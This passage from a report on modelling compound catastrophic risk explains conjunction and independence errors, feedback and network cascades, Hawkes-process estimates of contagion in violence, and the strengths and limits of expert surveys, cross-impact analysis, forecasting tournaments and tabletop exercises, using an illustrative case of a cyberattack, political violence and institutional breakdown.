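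Changing the chance of S also changes the overall chances of A, E and I. An analyst who trusts those overall figures should adjust the other entries to preserve them, and should also test several changes together. The joint probability is about 0.03 per cent if all four inputs take their low values and 2.9 per cent if they all take their high values.

Murray and colleagues use sensitivity tests to find where more evidence would help most and which disagreements between experts most affect the result, since experts may disagree strongly about a number that has little effect on it.

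### Two opposite errors

People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a simple one. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group gave higher probabilities. This is a mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, because an invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension.

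One possible explanation is that people who are asked how likely it is that both events will happen instead estimate how likely the suspension would be if the invasion happened. In the illustrative network, the chance that A, E and I all happen is 0.91 per cent, but the chance that I happens if A and E both do is 0.0091 / 0.02, or about 46 per cent. Someone who has just read a convincing account of an attack and a wave of killings could easily give the 46 per cent figure when asked for the joint probability.

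Readers could make this mistake with Kasirzadeh's MISTER story, which includes a cyberattack on three continents. Each further detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told, which is a reason to estimate the probability of a whole class of scenarios, as Paté-Cornell recommends. This doesn't count against Kasirzadeh's general hypothesis, because many other stories would also satisfy it.

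Sceptics can make the opposite error by dividing a catastrophe into many steps and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent. Suppose that a disaster requires five steps, each with an overall chance of 30 per cent. Multiplying gives 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. But suppose also that one common driver, with a 20 per cent chance, raises the probability of every step to 90 per cent, and that each step has a 15 per cent chance without it. Each still has an overall chance of 30 per cent, but the chance of all five is

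0.20 × 0.9⁵ + 0.80 × 0.15⁵ = 0.118, or about 12 per cent,

nearly 50 times as high. Paté-Cornell lists unchecked assumptions of independence among the classic errors of risk analysis.

The remedy is to estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. The experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated an attacker's chance of success with each tactic, given success with the one before. Even this method can leave out some dependence between factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

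### Do invented numbers give false precision?

A critic could say that this arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. "0.3625 per cent" has four significant figures, but nobody knows whether the chance of S is 20 per cent or 10. In *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, Iskandar (2026) makes a related criticism of standard practice, warning that a single joint model built on weak evidence can give "a misleading impression of precision".

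Iskandar proposes calculating bounds instead. The analyst gives a range of possible distributions for each uncertain input. Where she doesn't know how the inputs depend on one another, a computer searches for the lowest and highest results that any dependence would allow. Iskandar demonstrates this with a decision about how many imported animals to test for disease, where an outbreak could cost anywhere from 5 million to 20 million. Analyses that ignored or simplified dependence understated the range of possible outcomes.

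Bounds are safer than a single number but can be too wide to use. The ranges estimated separately for the three events were 1 to 36 per cent for A, 4 to 39 per cent for E and 2 to 32 per cent for I. Without assumptions about how the events depend on each other, their joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 32 per cent. A government can't plan much with a range that wide, so the analyst has to add assumptions about causes and label them as such.

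The best reply to the critic is that analysts who avoid numbers are still guessing. Someone who calls the combined threat "significant" has also made assumptions about how the threats depend on each other, but nobody can check them. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears, people know that they should review the model. This check works well for common cyberattacks, which produce new figures every year, but much less well for a combination of events with a 0.91 per cent chance of happening in five years. For such a combination, the analyst has to test the parts of the model instead.

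*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes Paté-Cornell's scale for ranking treatments of uncertainty from 0 to 5. Level 0 only identifies the hazard, and level 3 gives a single best estimate, such as 0.91 per cent. Level 5 gives several curves, each showing the probabilities of different amounts of harm, so that readers can see how far experts or data sources disagree. In the illustrative case, an analyst would be more honest to report "somewhere around 1 per cent, and possibly ten times lower" than "0.91 per cent".

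Decision-makers may also want to know how good the evidence is, which a single probability doesn't show. The same 1 per cent could come from thousands of observations or from one person's guess, and Paté-Cornell accepts that some people will reasonably be more cautious about the guess.

The critic's point applies to the arrows as well as the numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* calls the structure of a Bayesian network a strong assumption that can be hard to validate, and a sensitivity test that changes only the numbers leaves it untouched. Suppose that a war has no effect on AI-enabled attacks, so that A has a 10 per cent chance either way. Removing that one arrow lowers the joint probability from 0.91 to 0.32 per cent:

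0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0032

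## Modelling overload, feedback and cascades

The Bayesian network in the illustrative case has no dates, no feedback loops and no limit on how many emergencies the country can handle at once. Each event in it also happens at most once, although in reality one round of violence can lead to another. Analysts need other models to study order, delay, limited capacity and repeated effects. The numbers in the worked examples below are again illustrative.

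### Overload

Suppose a state has a response capacity of 100 units, and a blackout and a wave of political violence each need 60. The state can handle either one alone, but if both happen in the same week, they need 120 units, leaving a shortfall of 20. An analyst who studied each emergency separately and added the two shortfalls would expect none.

A short delay between crises can prevent overload. Suppose the need created by each crisis halves every week. If the violence starts a week after the blackout, the blackout requires only 30 units by then, so the total is 90 and the state copes.

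Cuts in capacity can go unnoticed for years. If the state's capacity falls by a fifth, from 100 units to 80, the state can still handle either emergency alone, but the unmet need when both happen at once doubles from 20 units to 40.

The example treats all units as interchangeable, but police officers can't repair transformers. Two emergencies overload a state only if they need the same people, money or leaders, so an analyst should list each resource separately and look for those that both emergencies would use. The National Guard and the governor's time are likely examples.

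### Feedback

Now suppose that each round of disruption causes g times as much in the next round. A first shock of 1 unit causes g units, then g², then g³, and the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g), if g is less than 1.

| g | Total, as a multiple of the first shock | Share of the total after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 23% |
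| 1 or more | No limit within the model | – |

A small change in g matters most when g is close to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. Stronger loops also take more rounds to die out. When g is 0.9, more than half of the disruption happens after the fifth round, so an early count of the damage would be far too low.

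If g is above 1, the disruption grows every round. If g stays at 1.1, the total after ten rounds is about 16 times the first shock. Real loops eventually stop because g falls, as police arrest a group's most active members, its remaining supporters get tired or frightened, or political leaders call for calm. If g starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.2 each round, the total is only about 5 times the first shock.

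Overload can also strengthen feedback. Suppose that g is 0.5 while the state can meet every need, but rises to 1.2 when it can't, because people who get no help from the police start to arm themselves. A single emergency of 60 units shrinks to 30, then 15, and so on. Two at once make 120 units, which overload the state and grow to 144 and then 173. This is a simple example of a perfect storm, in which emergencies that would each fade alone escalate because they coincide.

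### Cascades through networks

The feedback formula treats society as a single mass, but disruption spreads between particular people and places. The sociologist Duncan Watts presented the best-known network model of this spread in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). Each person has some randomly chosen neighbours and a threshold, for example 18 per cent. A person joins a protest once at least that share of their neighbours have joined, and never leaves. The simulation starts with one protester.

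With a threshold of 18 per cent, someone with five neighbours will join a protest if one of them is protesting (20 per cent), but someone with six will not (17 per cent). A single protester can therefore start a large cascade only if enough people with five or fewer neighbours form a connected group. The protest will not spread if people have fewer than about one neighbour on average, because the network is too fragmented, or more than about six, because one protesting neighbour is not enough to persuade most people.

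Near the upper limit, large cascades are very rare but enormous. In one set of 1,000 trials, Watts found only one large cascade, and it spread through the whole network. Nothing about the first protester would have distinguished that trial from the others. A society in this condition would look stable for years, so years without a large cascade would be weak evidence of safety.

In the model, large cascades become more likely when people's thresholds vary more, but less likely when the number of neighbours they have varies more.

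Watts had too little data on the sizes of real cascades to check these results. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) points out that his model covers sudden cascades from a single starting point, but some behaviour spreads widely in other ways, for example when many people adopt it spontaneously. This limitation matters for political unrest, because millions of people can see the same news about a disputed election and decide to protest without waiting for their neighbours.

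Sergey Buldyrev, a physicist, and his colleagues studied failures that spread between two networks instead of within one. Their example is the blackout that affected much of Italy on 28 September 2003. Power stations needed the communication network for control, and the communication network needed electricity. In the model that Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) present in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, each power station depends on one communication node, and that node depends on the same power station. The cascade has three steps:

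1. Some power stations fail at random, and the communication nodes that depend on them fail too.
2. Any communication nodes that have lost their connection to the main part of their network stop working, and so do their power stations.
3. Any power stations that this cuts off from the main grid stop working as well, and the process repeats until nothing more fails.

For two large random networks, the system survives only if the share of power stations left after the first failures is at least 2.4554 divided by the average number of links per node. With an average of four links per node, that minimum is 61 per cent, so the system collapses once about 39 per cent of the stations have failed. A single random network with the same average would not break up completely until 75 per cent had failed. The double network also collapses abruptly. Just above the minimum, about 31 per cent of the nodes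 still work at the end of the cascade, but just below it almost none do.

Later researchers found that this result depends on the shape of the networks. Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011), in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?*, confirmed the abrupt collapse for random networks. But when they arranged the nodes in a grid, with links only between close neighbours, the decline was gradual, even more so than in a single network. Power lines mostly connect nearby places, so real networks may be more like this grid layout.

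How failures spread also matters. When a power line fails, its current shifts to other lines and may overload distant ones, not just neighbouring ones. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) models this and finds that closer links between power and communications make the system less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) finds that the real Italian network is robust to total failure, although parts of it are very vulnerable.

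An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that more connections make the United States more fragile. None of these results gives the probability of event A. The Buldyrev model doesn't include repairs, so it can't be used to estimate whether an outage would last at least a week, as event A requires.

### Modelling averages or individuals

A system dynamics model tracks a few quantities, such as the number of armed extremists or the level of public trust, and how fast they rise and fall. For example, a movement might gain recruits when trust falls and lose members when police make arrests. Such a model handles delays well and needs few numbers, but it usually treats everyone in a group as identical.

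An agent-based model simulates each person separately. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example of why this can matter. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot without encouragement, another will join when one person is rioting, a third when two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter instead needs to see two, the riot stops at one person. The average number of rioters a person needs to see before joining has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a model based on averages would miss the difference.

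Agent-based models have the opposite weakness, because the analyst has to invent a rule for how people behave. *Cognitive cascades* reports simulations of how beliefs spread among 500 agents in the same network under different rules. When agents could adopt a belief from any one neighbour, it spread to the entire network. When they needed a certain share of their neighbours to hold it, nobody changed their mind. When they accepted only messages fairly close to what they already believed, a gradual series of messages converted everyone, but a single strong message didn't.

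An analyst can sensibly start with a system dynamics model and then check whether its main result still holds in a model where people differ. If it doesn't, the analyst needs evidence about how people influence one another before relying on either model.

### Interacting AI systems

AI could cause simultaneous failures if many organisations depend on the same few models. Suppose ten utilities each have a 1 per cent yearly chance that their AI system fails, and each failure needs 12 units of response capacity. If the utilities use unrelated systems, the chance of needing more than 100 units in a year is practically zero. If they all use one model, and any failure affects all of them at once, there is a 1 per cent yearly chance of needing 120 units. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

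AI agents could also cause trouble by reacting to one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores this with two scenarios. In the first, AI agents trading electricity in a smart grid may all react in the same way and make the market volatile, or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. In the second, agents in social welfare begin to score people even though nobody designed a scoring system. The scenarios are exploratory and don't provide probabilities. If such agents accidentally caused a blackout, it wouldn't count as event A, which requires an attack, but it would use up the same response capacity.

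*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates risks that follow a linear path to harm from those that involve feedback loops or cascades. It classes the misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as linear, because the path leads directly from a capable model to an attacker and then to the victims. This distinction is useful, but it depends on where the analysis ends, since a successful attack may set off reprisals that involve feedback or cascades.

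### What researchers have measured

For political violence, researchers have estimated g directly. They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model first applied to earthquakes and their aftershocks. In its basic form, the rate of attacks at time t is

μ + Σ gωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the background rate of attacks that no earlier attack triggered. The sum covers every past attack, at times tᵢ. Each one triggers g further attacks on average, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades.

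Jun and Cook (2022), in *Flexible multivariate spatio-temporal Hawkes process models of terrorism*, fitted more elaborate versions to 3,170 Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Their best-fitting model put g at 1.00, where the formula gives no finite total. Another version, with different assumptions about how the effect fades over time and distance, put g at 0.85, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.73 to 0.97. When g is near 1, the total can't be estimated precisely even from thousands of attacks, and across this interval it ranges from about 4 to more than 30 attacks for each background attack.

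The same method can measure whether one kind of violence triggers another. *Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* (2025) examines attacks on both sides of the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan from 2018 to 2021. An attack in the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa triggered an average of 0.08 more attacks in the province and 0.438 in Afghanistan. An attack in two Afghan provinces triggered an average of 0.238 more there and 0.147 in Pakistan. Including the initial attack, each attack in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa leads to a total of about 1.9 when cross-border effects are counted, compared with about 1.1 when only the Pakistani side is considered. The estimate of 0.438 is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.10 to 0.78.

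In these models, a common driver can look like contagion. If an army withdraws and attacks increase for months as a result, each attack will seem to have triggered the next. The border study reduces this problem by letting the background rate change over time. This may partly explain why its Afghan figure is so much lower than Jun and Cook's, although the two studies also cover different periods and places. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) reports that the parameters vary between regions and can change during a conflict, as they did for bombings in Northern Ireland.

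The closest American evidence is about mass shootings, most of which aren't political. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (2020) estimates that background events make up roughly 10 to 55 per cent of all events in most of its datasets. That implies a g between about 0.45 and 0.9, or about 2 to 10 events in total for each background event. Researchers have also disputed whether mass killings are contagious. *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* compares the two views using 232 cases from 2006 to 2013 and finds that a model with contagion fits better, because more killings than expected happened within a few days of another.

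| Quantity | Best evidence | Status for the illustrative case |
|---|---|---|
| Further attacks that each attack triggers | Afghanistan, Pakistan, Nigeria and US mass shootings | Measured, but not for organised political violence in the United States |
| How long the effect lasts | From a few hours to several months, depending on the place and the model | Measured elsewhere |
| Effect of a cyberattack on violence, or of violence on institutions | None comparable | Guess |
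| Response capacity, and how much each emergency needs | Staffing figures | Mostly guess |
| Thresholds at which people join political violence | Simulations | Guess |

The missing numbers matter most for a perfect storm because they connect the three hazards. Events A, E and I are too rare to fit a Hawkes process to, but researchers could try it with smaller, more frequent events, such as cyberattacks on local governments and threats against officials.

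### Testing a conclusion against other guesses

When the inputs are guesses, an analyst can still check whether a conclusion holds for all plausible inputs. In the example of the state with 100 units of capacity, g is 0.5 normally and higher during an overload, and two emergencies strike at once. The table shows whether the disruption dies out if the state adds 25 units of capacity, if it lowers the overload value of g by 0.3, or if the second emergency instead comes two rounds after the first.

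| Need per emergency | g during overload | 25 more units | g lower by 0.3 | Two rounds apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 | Dies out | Dies out | Dies out |
| 70 | 1.2 | Grows | Dies out | Dies out |
| 60 | 1.5 | Dies out | Grows | Dies out |
| 70 | 1.5 | Grows | Grows | Dies out |

Adding capacity works better than weakening the loop in the third row but not in the second, so the analyst shouldn't call it the better option without stronger evidence. A gap helps in all four combinations, but extremists could remove it by choosing when to act.

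The analyst next looks for a guess that, if wrong, would overturn the surviving conclusion. One such guess is the normal value of g, which the table keeps at 0.5. After two rounds, an emergency that began at 70 units still needs 70 × g², and the second emergency adds another 70. The total passes 100 if g is above about 0.65. The analyst can then report that the gap protects the state as long as each round of disruption is less than about two-thirds of the one before, and compare that threshold with how quickly past emergencies subsided.

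## Using expert surveys, forecasts and exercises

When there is no data for estimating an effect, such as that of a week-long blackout on American institutions, analysts have to ask people for their judgement. They can survey experts, consult forecasters, or observe exercises in which players act out a crisis. However, most surveys and forecasts cover one danger at a time, while a claim about compound risk depends on how the dangers affect one another.

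### What 272 experts expect from AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts in 37 countries. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the survey in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own.

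The experts considered 24 risks from AI over the five years to September 2030. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy around the world. Between 34 and 163 experts judged each risk.

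On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if governments and companies add no new safeguards. The table shows the five risks they considered most severe overall.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
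| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different panel of similar experts, not how close it is to the truth.

The figures are also easy to misread as chances of mass death. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* describes the top results as a one-in-five chance of something that could kill millions. But an expert who expected $100 billion in losses and no deaths would have given the same answer. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

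The 21 per cent figure for weapons and cyberattacks also cannot replace the estimate for event A, because it covers the whole world and includes biological and autonomous weapons, while event A requires a long loss of an essential service in the United States.

Neil Thompson of MIT points out that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks this high as intolerable (University of Queensland, 2026). That is a good argument for taking precautions, but engineers base their figures for reactors and aircraft on tests and operating records, and the AI experts had far less evidence. Some had nominated themselves for the survey, and all rated the risks in their own specialities, so they may be more worried than other experts would be.

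### Whether the figures can be combined

These results don't establish how likely it is that at least one of the 18 risks will lead to catastrophe. If each had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the probability would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. But it could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the chance of the most likely catastrophe, if the others happened only alongside that one. The survey is consistent with anything from 21.5 to 100 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they didn't assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

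The chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks as well as one from concentration of power is just as uncertain. It would be 3.8 per cent if the two were independent (0.21 × 0.18), but the survey's results are consistent with anything from 0 to 18 per cent.

The way the categories are defined makes them even harder to combine. An AI system that helps someone design a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk, so one attack could appear in two rows. Competition between developers could make several of the other catastrophes more likely, so it is really a common driver.

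If the experts who give one risk a high probability also give another a high probability, this shows only that some experts are more pessimistic than others, not that either risk makes the other more likely.

### The World Economic Forum's map

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) maps 33 global risks and the connections between them. The map is based on a survey in August and September 2025, in which 934 people from business, government, universities and other organisations each saw ten randomly chosen risks. For each risk, they named up to five others that it would be likely to trigger. The map leaves out any link that fewer than 25 per cent of respondents named.

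Each person judged ten of the 33 risks, so about 283 of the 934 would have judged any particular one. If the 25 per cent threshold refers to those people, about 70 of them were enough to put a link on the map. Someone who picked five consequences at random from the other 32 risks would name any given one 16 per cent of the time, so the threshold isn't very far above chance.

Inequality is the most connected risk on the map. The harmful effects of AI are linked to polarisation, misinformation, cyber insecurity and disruption of critical infrastructure, but not to armed conflict or violence within a country. Polarisation is linked to violence within a country, so a reader could easily infer a chain from AI through polarisation to violence.

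The survey doesn't establish that AI leads to violence through polarisation. Different respondents may have linked AI to polarisation and polarisation to violence, and they didn't have to say how likely either effect was. The lack of a link between AI and armed conflict in the results is also weak evidence that none exists, because respondents could record only five consequences of AI and would have had to leave out conflict if they considered it the sixth most likely.

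Respondents also ranked the risks by severity, putting polarisation third over the next two years, armed conflict involving states fifth, violence within countries 25th and the harmful effects of AI 30th. Over ten years, AI rises to fifth. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI's short-term rank may be low because respondents counted its effects under other risks, such as misinformation, which came second over the same period.

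The report describes a scenario in which unemployment caused by AI could drive extremism, and distrust and surveillance could add to the resulting instability in self-reinforcing loops. Its survey did not measure any such loop.

### The Cascade Institute's criticisms

In 2024, Lawrence and colleagues at the Cascade Institute criticised earlier editions of the Forum's report, and most of their criticism applies to the new one. They object that such lists mix stresses, such as polarisation, which builds up over years, with triggers, such as the bursting of an asset bubble, which can happen in days. The map would use the same arrow to show that polarisation makes a country more vulnerable to violence and that a market crash sets off unrest, although a government would need different precautions for each.

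They also suspect that respondents choose whatever is in the news. Only four of the top ten risks in the 2023 report were still in the top ten a year later. In the latest short-term ranking, geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions and tariffs, rose from ninth to first after a year of trade disputes. The rise isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since a trade war makes headlines partly because it is dangerous, and a two-year outlook should change when the world does. Crime's fall of 14 places in one year in the ten-year ranking is harder to defend.

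Their complaint that the map is static matters most for a perfect storm. The map doesn't show whether polarisation leads to violence within a week or after a decade, or whether the violence then adds to the polarisation. The survey question also let respondents name only risks that another risk would trigger, not risks it would make less likely, so the map would show no dampening effects even if every respondent believed in them.

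The map is still useful as a source of possible links. An analyst can draw one as a dotted arrow and look elsewhere for evidence of it.

### Cross-impact analysis

In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate the numbers that the Forum's map lacks. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the method in 1966, starting with a promotional card game that an aluminium company gave away. Each card described a future event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the chances of others.

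*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) explains the full procedure. Experts first estimate the probability of each event. Then, for every ordered pair of events, they estimate the probability of the second if the first happens. The second step requires n² − n estimates for n events, so three events require six estimates and 40 events require 1,560.

For A, E and I, with the rounded starting values of 10, 10 and 5 per cent, an expert might give these illustrative answers:

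| | Chance of A | Chance of E | Chance of I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| If A happens | – | 20% | 15% |
| If E happens | 20% | – | 15% |
| If I happens | 30% | 30% | – |

The analyst has to check that the answers are consistent with one another. For example, if A has a 10 per cent chance of happening and I has a 5 per cent chance, the chance of I after A can't exceed 50 per cent. If it were 60 per cent, A and I would happen together in 6 per cent of possible futures (0.10 × 0.60), but I happens in only 5 per cent of them.

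A stricter check uses each of the two answers about a pair to calculate the chance that both events happen. For A and I, the answer for I after A gives 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 per cent, and the answer for A after I gives 0.05 × 0.30, also 1.5 per cent, so the two answers are consistent.

If A makes I more likely, the chance of A given I must be higher than 10 per cent, because the futures in which I happens include some in which A happened first and helped to cause it. This is true even if I has no effect on A. Many experts would fail this check at first. They might leave the figure at 10 per cent because a constitutional crisis seems unlikely to cause a cyberattack. An analyst who reads the 30 per cent as the effect of I on A would wrongly draw a causal arrow from I to A.

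*A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) offers a simpler way to ask. Experts estimate how many times more likely one event becomes when another is known to occur. In this example, the multiplier for A and I is 3, whether calculated as 0.15/0.05 or, in the other direction, as 0.30/0.10. The multiplier is always the same in both directions, so three answers can replace six. Some evidence also suggests that people judge relative sizes better than absolute numbers.

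Even a consistent table does not determine the chance that all three events happen. With these answers, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1.5 per cent. The starting values alone would allow up to 5 per cent, but the narrower range still includes 0.05 per cent, the result if the events were independent.

Gordon's method fills the gap by assuming that separate effects on the odds multiply. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A and E each raise the odds of I from 0.053 to 0.176, a factor of about 3.35. If both happen, the odds of I are 0.053 × 3.35 × 3.35, or about 0.59, a probability of 37 per cent. A computer runs through the events thousands of times in random order, adjusts the odds after each one, and counts how often each event occurs.

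The 37 per cent figure is an assumption that nobody was asked about. The true figure could be higher if A and E exhausted the same police and emergency workers, or lower if either event alone would give officials all the pretext they needed. The analyst should therefore also ask the expert how likely I is if both A and E happen. If the expert says 40 per cent, the chance of all three is 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8 per cent, which is 16 times the figure for independent events.

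Simulation is also a poor way to study rare combinations. If a combination's true probability is 0.8 per cent, 1,000 runs would typically produce it between 3 and 14 times, so the estimate could easily be less than half the true value or nearly twice it. Roponen and Salo avoid this problem by calculating the probabilities directly, and their method finds the best fit when experts' answers conflict. They applied it to the future of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces and showed how to turn the results into a Bayesian network.

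### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events such as the result of an election, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

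Bright Line Watch collected forecasts from people and AI systems on whether a court order would be defied, and these ranged from 11 to 45 per cent. If the event happens, a forecast of 45 per cent will have a Brier score of 0.30 and one of 11 per cent will have a score of 0.79, where lower is better. If it doesn't happen, they will score 0.20 and 0.01. Comparing scores across dozens of such questions can show whether people or AI systems forecast better, but a single question can't.

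Tournaments have shown that some people are better at forecasting than others. In one that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified the most accurate 2 per cent of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters. They generally remained more accurate in later years, so luck doesn't explain their success. But most of the questions concerned events less than a year away. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' political forecasts were little better than chance when they looked about five years ahead, which is the length of the illustrative case.

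Rare catastrophes are even harder to forecast, because forecasters get so few results to learn from. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, and another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance. Even if the first forecaster is right, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the disasters happens (0.99¹⁰⁰), so 100 results might not be enough to settle a tenfold disagreement.

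Such disagreements are common. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the typical AI specialist gave AI about a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the typical superforecaster gave it about 0.4 per cent. Superforecasters have the better record on short-term questions, but nobody knows whether that skill extends to unprecedented events. The specialists know more about the technology, but may have chosen their field because they were already worried.

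Tournaments have also produced much lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 than the MIT survey did. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. In the tournaments, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, so the gap mainly reflects the difference in definitions. Saeri and colleagues nevertheless accept that their experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time.

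Tournaments can test interactions with conditional questions, such as how likely I is if A happens first. But the organisers would cancel that question if A didn't happen, so with a 10 per cent chance of A they would cancel it nine times out of ten. Questions about smaller events would produce more results. In a tournament before the 2028 election, forecasters could estimate how likely counties are to miss their deadline for certifying the result if they suffer a cyberattack, and how likely they are to miss it if they don't.

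### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is a role-playing game in which people with relevant experience act as officials, campaigns or armed groups. In June 2020, the law professor Rosa Brooks and the historian Nils Gilman organised a series called the Transition Integrity Project. More than 100 people took part, including former officials, campaign staff and journalists. They played out four versions of that year's presidential election: an unclear result, a clear win for Joe Biden, a narrow win for Biden, and a win for Donald Trump in the electoral college but not in the popular vote. Only the clear Biden win avoided serious street violence and a political crisis.

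Some of what the players imagined came true. Trump's allies pressed state legislators to overturn the results and organised rival slates of electors. A mob attacked the Capitol, but Biden still took office on time.

Conservative critics objected that the players on Trump's side were mostly his opponents, who might have made him more ruthless than he would be. The players on Biden's side also came across as ruthless, refusing to concede in the version that Trump won. When Trump won the real election of 2024, this time with the popular vote as well, Kamala Harris conceded the next day. A likely reason is that players risk nothing by escalating, while real politicians can lose their careers or go to prison.

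Later exercises started from more extreme situations. In January 2023 the Vet Voice Foundation, a veterans' organisation, simulated a coup attempt in which some members of the military sided with the losing candidate's supporters. Former politicians and officials played the president and his advisers, and had six hours to respond. They kept control without invoking the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops inside the country. In 2024 the Democracy Futures Project ran five exercises about a president who abuses his powers, and found that the people trying to restrain him were at a serious disadvantage.

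The results of an exercise depend largely on its designers' assumptions. Vet Voice assumed that some soldiers would rebel, so its exercise couldn't show how likely a rebellion was. Three of the four Transition Integrity Project games ended in crisis, but this doesn't mean that the chance of a crisis was 75 per cent, because the organisers chose which election scenarios to play. If they had chosen three clear Biden wins and one unclear result, they might have reported one crisis in four.

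Exercises are better for finding links that an analyst has missed. A player who has to run a state during a blackout may discover that the same National Guard units are supposed to deliver fuel and protect the vote-counting centres. The analyst can then check this against the state's real emergency plans.

Organisers could study interactions by giving several similar teams the same disputed election and adding a blackout beforehand in half of the games. If the teams with the blackout failed to certify the result on time more often, that would be some evidence of a link. However, it would only be evidence of how players behave in a game, and organisers can rarely run enough games to rule out chance.

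### Asking for conditional judgements

A good question about two linked events specifies their order and dates. "How likely is institutional breakdown after a cyberattack?" could refer to the following week or the following four years. The analyst could instead ask experts, "If a cyberattack cut off electricity to two million people for ten days in October 2028, how likely is it that the lawful winner of the election couldn't take office on 20 January 2029?"

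She also has to tell the experts what else to assume. If they hear only that an attack has happened, they may infer that the country is at war and raise their estimates. Raising them is correct if she wants the joint probability. If she wants to know what preventing the attack would achieve, she should describe the war in the question and ask for one estimate with the attack and one without it.

Counts make it easier for experts to check their own answers. Suppose that, of 1,000 possible versions of the five years, A happens in 100 and I in 50. If an expert thinks I has a 15 per cent chance after A, then I happens in 15 of the 100 versions with an attack. The other 35 cases of I must fall among the 900 versions without an attack, so the chance of I without an attack is about 4 per cent. If that seems too low, the expert should change one of the earlier answers.

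It is hard to find experts who can judge how an attack could lead to institutional breakdown, because the question spans two fields. A power grid specialist may know little about election law, while an election lawyer may not know how long repairs take. Each expert should write down their estimates before any group discussion of the sequence of events, so that the more confident speaker doesn't decide the result. The analyst should also ask each expert how the attack might make institutional breakdown less likely, since people who have just imagined a disaster may not think of this.

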